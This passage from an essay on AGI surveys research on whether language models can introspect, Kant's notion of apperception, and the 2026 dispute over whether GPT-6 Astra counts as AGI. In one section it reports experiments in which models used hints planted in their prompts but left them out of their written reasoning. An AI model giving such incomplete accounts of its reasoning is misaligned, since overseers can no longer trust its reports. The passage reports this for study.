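| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

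The studies used different settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the open models detected planted concepts much more often than they named them correctly. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They add that a planted concept makes a model more likely to mention that concept anyway, so even a correct name may not come from introspection.

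Some information about the injected concept may reach the model's answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model's guesses among nine concepts carried about 1.05 bits of information, out of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits needed for perfect identification. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The last row of the table also suggests that models under-report, perhaps because training teaches them to deny having thoughts.

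### What are the models detecting?

Singh and colleagues doubt that these models detect changes to their activations as such. In some trials, they injected no concept but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B often classified these trials as injected thoughts. It did little better than chance at choosing between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and neither.

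The model may therefore detect only that something is odd, without being able to tell why. In Lindsey's trials, the text was the same whether or not he had planted a concept, so whatever the model detected must have been internal. Detecting it still doesn't amount to knowing that someone has altered the model's activations.

Even a perfect score would not show how the model detects injections. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule would detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states, and Lindsey agrees that his experiments do not show one directly.

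*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a circuit in Gemma in which some components respond to injected disturbances in many different directions and suppress other components that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The circuit is more complicated than a single threshold, but it may still detect disturbances without any self-understanding. It is absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injected disturbance about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

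A state can also influence a model strongly without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes planting a state that represents pain, which changed a model's behaviour. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, no way of asking raised the rate of reports more than 2.2 percentage points above matched controls. The state is a pattern of activations, so neither a report nor its absence would show whether the model suffers.

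Models may have access to only a small part of their processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies a small set of patterns in Claude that the model can report and change on request, while it is less able to report the rest. Similarly, people can describe a plan to go shopping but not how their brains keep them upright.

In December 2026, Derek Shiller of Eleos AI reran a year's worth of injection tests on many models. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The companies that own the most promising models do not let outsiders inspect those models' activations. On present evidence, some models can sometimes detect some of their internal states, but their reports are not reliable enough to use without checking.

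### Apperception, and a program built on it

None of these experiments tests answerability directly. The idea goes back to Kant, who held in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that it must be possible for "I think" to accompany all of a person's representations. He called the resulting unity the unity of apperception. On this view, a person's thoughts belong to one mind because she is responsible for making them fit together. If Anna believes that the last train leaves at ten and Ben believes that it leaves at eleven, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. If Anna believes both, she has to give up at least one.

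Anna does not need to observe her own thinking to do this. She may have forgotten where she got either belief, or be wrong about it, and still see that she cannot keep both. Kant required only that a thinker be able to add "I think" to a belief, not that she always do so. Someone can therefore be answerable for her beliefs even if she is bad at detecting her internal states.

The computer scientist Richard Evans and his colleagues tried to build Kant's requirement into a program called the Apperception Engine. In *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), they define apperception as "assimilating sensory information into a coherent unified whole". The program searches for a theory, written in logic, that explains a sequence of sensor readings. Suppose a sensor pointed at a lamp reads red, green, red, green. The program might propose that there is one lamp, that it is always exactly one of these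 colours, and that it changes at every step. It would then predict that the next reading will be red.

A theory could reproduce the readings by merely listing them, so the program accepts only theories that satisfy four unity conditions. Relations must link all the objects, as positions in a single space do. Constraints, such as the rule that a lamp is never both red and green, must link the concepts. The state of the world at each moment must satisfy all the constraints, and causal rules must connect each state to the next.

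*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) reports tests on simple rhythms and tunes, objects that pass behind one another, and sequence puzzles from intelligence tests, among other tasks. The program had to predict later readings, reconstruct earlier ones and fill in gaps. It clearly outperformed the neural networks its designers compared it with, though those were much weaker than today's. It did noticeably worse when they switched off any one of the four unity conditions.

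This is good evidence that a reasoner learns more from a few observations if it has to fit them into one coherent theory. But the program has only part of what answerability requires. Its designers built the conditions into its search, and nobody can ask it to defend a theory or give it a reason to withdraw one. It also has no estimate of its own abilities, so it forms coherent theories without understanding itself.

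### Correcting errors on unfamiliar problems

The main argument for requiring self-understanding is that a reasoner won't correct its errors on unfamiliar problems unless it can notice them. Someone has usually prepared an answer or a test for a familiar problem, but on a new one the reasoner often has to suspect a mistake before anyone can confirm it.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it detects and corrects four out of five errors, it gets each step right 99% of the time and solves the whole problem about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

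The system needs some knowledge of its own abilities to decide which steps to check. It also helps if the system can predict its own behaviour, such as a tendency to lose minus signs. When two of its results conflict, it needs answerability, because it has to give up at least one. The farm-building game showed that noticing an error is not enough.

The argument gives little reason to require that a system detect its internal states. Someone might check a sum because she feels unsure of it, or because she habitually does every sum twice. Either way, she checks it by redoing the sum, which doesn't involve examining her brain.

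### How well people know themselves

People have general intelligence and are often poor at introspection. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the fabric, and nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence that people judge how well they will remember something partly by how familiar it seems.

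Language models have a similar weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

The human evidence is a strong objection to requiring reliable detection of internal states for general intelligence. It also lowers the standard for knowledge of one's abilities, since people judge these imperfectly too. But it does not count against answerability, because a shopper who learns that the stockings are identical should withdraw her claim about the fabric even if she knows little about why she chose them.

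A definition of AGI that sets a minimum for every capacity still requires a system to match people's limited introspection. The injection test cannot show whether a system does, because nobody can plant a concept in a person's brain in the same controlled way, so Claude's 20% result has no human baseline. Tests that people can also take, such as estimating one's chance of answering a question correctly, are more useful here.

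### Checking from outside

A system with poor self-knowledge could also rely on others to find its mistakes. A proof checker can reject a bad proof however confident the system that wrote it was. An outsider can sometimes predict a model's faults as well as the model can. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked a question such as "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5% of the time.

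Outside checking can therefore largely substitute for a system's ability to predict its own behavior and detect its internal states. It can also make up for the system's poor knowledge of its own abilities where a good test exists. If the designers build the checker into the system, the system as a whole detects its own errors without any single part having to detect its own.

But checking cannot replace answerability, because a rejected proof is useful only if the system treats the rejection as a reason to change the proof and anything that relied on it. When no checker exists, the system also has to recognise that its answer needs support.

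A tester could examine this without access to activations by setting a long project in which misleading early evidence is likely to produce a false conclusion that later evidence contradicts. She would then check whether the system detects the conflict, abandons the false conclusion, and corrects the work that depended on it. People could do the same project, which would provide the human baseline that the injection test lacks.

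## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people would probably look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he said "I think it might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term.

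Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Huang plainly did, though that does not make his claim false.

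AGI Society says that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, but The Next Web says Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase leaves much undefined. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans it refers to, what the system is smarter at, and what tools it may use. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that most people's threshold might be crossed by the previous model, Astra or the next one.

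Huang had accepted a definition of AGI in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that it already could. "You said a billion," he added, "and you didn't say forever." Fortune (2026) noted at the time that few AI researchers would accept that test. A company's value depends on what investors will pay for it, and investors sometimes overvalue bad companies. TechSpot reports that Huang also called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call for the quarter that ended in August.

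### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, which publishes a journal and runs a conference series on AGI, tried to make up for the missing definition. On 10 September it compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. Its report says that no test is generally accepted and that many have not been run on Astra.

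| Test | What the system must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Pass for a human in conversation | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | From earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | None; Astra would need a robot |
| Employment test | Do an entire human job | Scores on separate work tasks |
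| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

ARC-AGI-3 is the only one of these that Astra clearly passed against a human baseline, and only with the adapter that preserved its reasoning. By November two rival models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, had come within about two points of that result. Any argument that this result makes Astra an AGI therefore applies almost as well to those two models.

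The AGI Society can fairly safely use earlier models as evidence about the imitation game, since a more capable successor could probably do as well in conversation. The Lovelace Test has a different problem. It was meant to detect originality, but a large language model could pass it with a dull poem, because nobody, including the model's designers, can trace in detail how it arrives at most of what it writes.

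The coffee test shows that judgments about AGI depend heavily on whether intelligence needs a body. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, handle office politics, tell a joke and get into a fight. Astra cannot grease a car on its own, so it falls short of Minsky's list. A definition based on theoretical and practical cognition would not count that inability against it.

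### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus responded to the launch with a test he had helped write almost two years earlier. It came from a December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the two list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. They say four tasks suit ordinary adults, two need an expert and four would stretch the most capable people alive. The list seems to run in that order.

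| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate, engaging obituaries; learn almost any new video game |
| Expert | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| Best humans | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

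Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. Developers may spend roughly a million dollars on computing and ten weeks of one person's time adapting a system to each task, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks AI is at least 91% likely to succeed. However, both have promised to donate whatever happens, so each risks only the choice of charity.

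On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI had failed at all ten, since some may never have been attempted. Under the bet's rules, the judges are to ask whether a task is feasible, even if nobody has attempted it. The bet runs until the end of 2027.

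AI looks close to doing some of the tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it could learn many video games, although nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 games moves until the player does. AI looks even closer to checking published proofs. Axiom Math's classification of the finite simple groups, finished the month after Marcus wrote, was a far larger job of that kind than any single paper. But Marcus and Brundage suggest requiring a system to succeed on 20 papers out of 20. A system that could handle 95% of such papers would pass only about a third of the time.

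The bet is too hard in one way and too easy in another to be a good test of human-level intelligence. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, including at least two of the hardest four, and probably no living person could do that. Passing would be impressive evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage say, but failing would not show that a system is below human level, which is roughly what Marcus needs it to show when he uses the test to challenge Brockman. A system could also pass without being able to follow a film or a novel. Most adults can do both, so a definition with a human minimum for every capacity would exclude that system.

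### The argument that AGI came earlier

Some researchers think AGI arrived years before Brockman and Huang said it had. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas separates generality from skill. In his view, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

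Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word, the basic training task of these models, is special even though it may also seem narrow. To predict how a page about cooking continues, a model has to learn something about cooking, and the same goes for law or chess. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He accepts that people work differently, since someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or compose music. But he finds no clear separation between language and reasoning in a language model, so there is no limit to what a user can ask for.

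He is right that generality and skill are different, which explains why people who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it is an AGI. But a model that accepts any request may still fail at many of them. GPT-4 would attempt almost any puzzle written in words, yet it scored 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning on the AGI Score. Wang's system NARS is general in the same sense, since it can try any problem it can represent. The argument therefore works for definitions that do not require a human level of skill, such as Goertzel and Pennachin's. Under definitions that do, the early models were general but not skilled enough to count as AGI.

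A comment in Nature in February 2026, by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, defends current AI by arguing that no individual human meets the standards that critics demand. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the Marcus and Brundage test as a minimum. It also fits DeepMind's profile, on which perhaps one person in eleven is above the median in all ten faculties. But it fails against a critic who names something that almost everyone can do and current AI cannot. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if there were not "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He gave no example, so this is a prediction, but a tester could check it, and it would count against Astra if it came true.

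### What the critics think is missing

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is close to a concession, because Goertzel is an experienced researcher, and a system that can do whatever he asks at his own standard is well above the median adult at those tasks. He may be a poor judge of Astra's creativity if he mostly gives it work he already knows how to do, because that leaves it little room to surprise him. The mathematics of 2026 contains surprising combinations of known ideas, but it is unclear whether it contains new concepts.

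Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, is more concerned with efficiency. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. People do learn from far less text. Astra was also expensive to run. ARC Prize reports that its 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if the run included all 135 games. Human players received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

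Whether Bach's complaint disqualifies Astra depends on the definition. It matters a lot under Chollet's, which is about efficient learning, but very little under a definition based only on what a system can do, since an inefficient system may still think well. Bach goes further and wants a system that has read less than people and learns "much better than us". No human meets that standard, so the Nature argument applies to it.

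For Marcus, the key question is reliability. He called Astra a genuine advance and was pleased that it builds explicit models of the games it plays, which he had long argued AI systems should do. But he questioned how robust that ability is, and expected trouble with open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check. Some evidence supports his doubts. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Astra can do tasks of up to 12 hours alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. A later estimate raises the 50% figure to about a working week, so these numbers may be too low, but GPT-5 shows the same kind of drop.

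The problem continued after Astra. In December Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. How bad that is depends on the number of repetitions. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99.9% of the time still has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred attempts. A person doing the same sum a hundred times might well slip too, so the result needs to be compared with human performance before anyone can call it subhuman.

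The last complaint is that Astra's learning doesn't last. 虎嗅网 notes that the model invents a useful shorthand for a game and loses it when the game ends. Asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning, Brockman said that what matters is whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to them, not whether its memory is in the weights or in a file of notes. This position amounts to functional mirroring, and it is reasonable. He also said that notes had taken OpenAI much further than anyone expected.

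He also said that OpenAI staff had spent much of the year writing instructions to teach the company's models the right way to do things there, and that some of them made Astra perform worse because it could find better methods by itself. This is to Astra's credit, but a new employee who found that half the office manual was out of date would normally stop following it and tell someone. Notes alone are not enough, because a system that learns through them also has to notice when they have become a hindrance and rewrite them. Of the four complaints, this one is the most damaging to a claim of human-level cognition, because nearly every adult can carry what she learned in one job into the next.

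Johnson has a more basic objection. She does not believe that Astra is an AGI, because no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to support that judgement. But if she is right, nobody can support the judgement that Astra is not an AGI either, so the question has no answer yet.

### Who is moving the standard?

Each side of the AGI debate accuses the other of changing the standard for intelligence. Researchers used to revise the standard whenever a machine met it, first with chess and later with Go and chatbots. Musser thinks the leading AI companies are now trying to remove it.

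Marcus answered Huang by complaining of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then switched to ten tasks that look more like superintelligence. The tasks come from a 2024 bet and the definition from 2025, so Marcus did not invent a harder test after seeing Astra's results. But he had endorsed a standard based on a well-educated adult, and he could have asked for Astra's AGI Score. Judging by GPT-5's results, long-term memory would have been a good place to look for a weakness.

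The charge against the companies is stronger. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, so TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* finds it odd that the company left GDPval, its own benchmark of such work, out of the launch. Brockman instead said that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. The claim had no legal effect, because OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped the AGI clause from their contract in April. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", which is hard to reconcile with treating its arrival as news.

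虎嗅网 argues that AGI cannot have arrived, because a real arrival would have ended the debate about it. This does not follow, because people could agree on all of Astra's abilities and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Biologists similarly agree about what viruses do but disagree about whether they are alive.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a vague destination, whose boundaries matter only as one gets close. Someone driving from Paris to the Alps can head south-east without deciding where the Alps begin, but once the road starts to climb, a passenger who asks whether they have arrived needs to say whether she means the foothills or the snow. Similarly, researchers in 2001 could work towards AGI without settling whether it must remember what happened last week. By September 2026, that was one of the main questions in deciding whether AGI had arrived.

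The comparison is imperfect because everyone in a car is equally close to the mountains, whereas Astra's abilities had advanced unevenly. It had passed nearly all humans at some kinds of mathematics while it still lacked a memory that most people take for granted, and further progress in mathematics would not bring its memory any closer to theirs.
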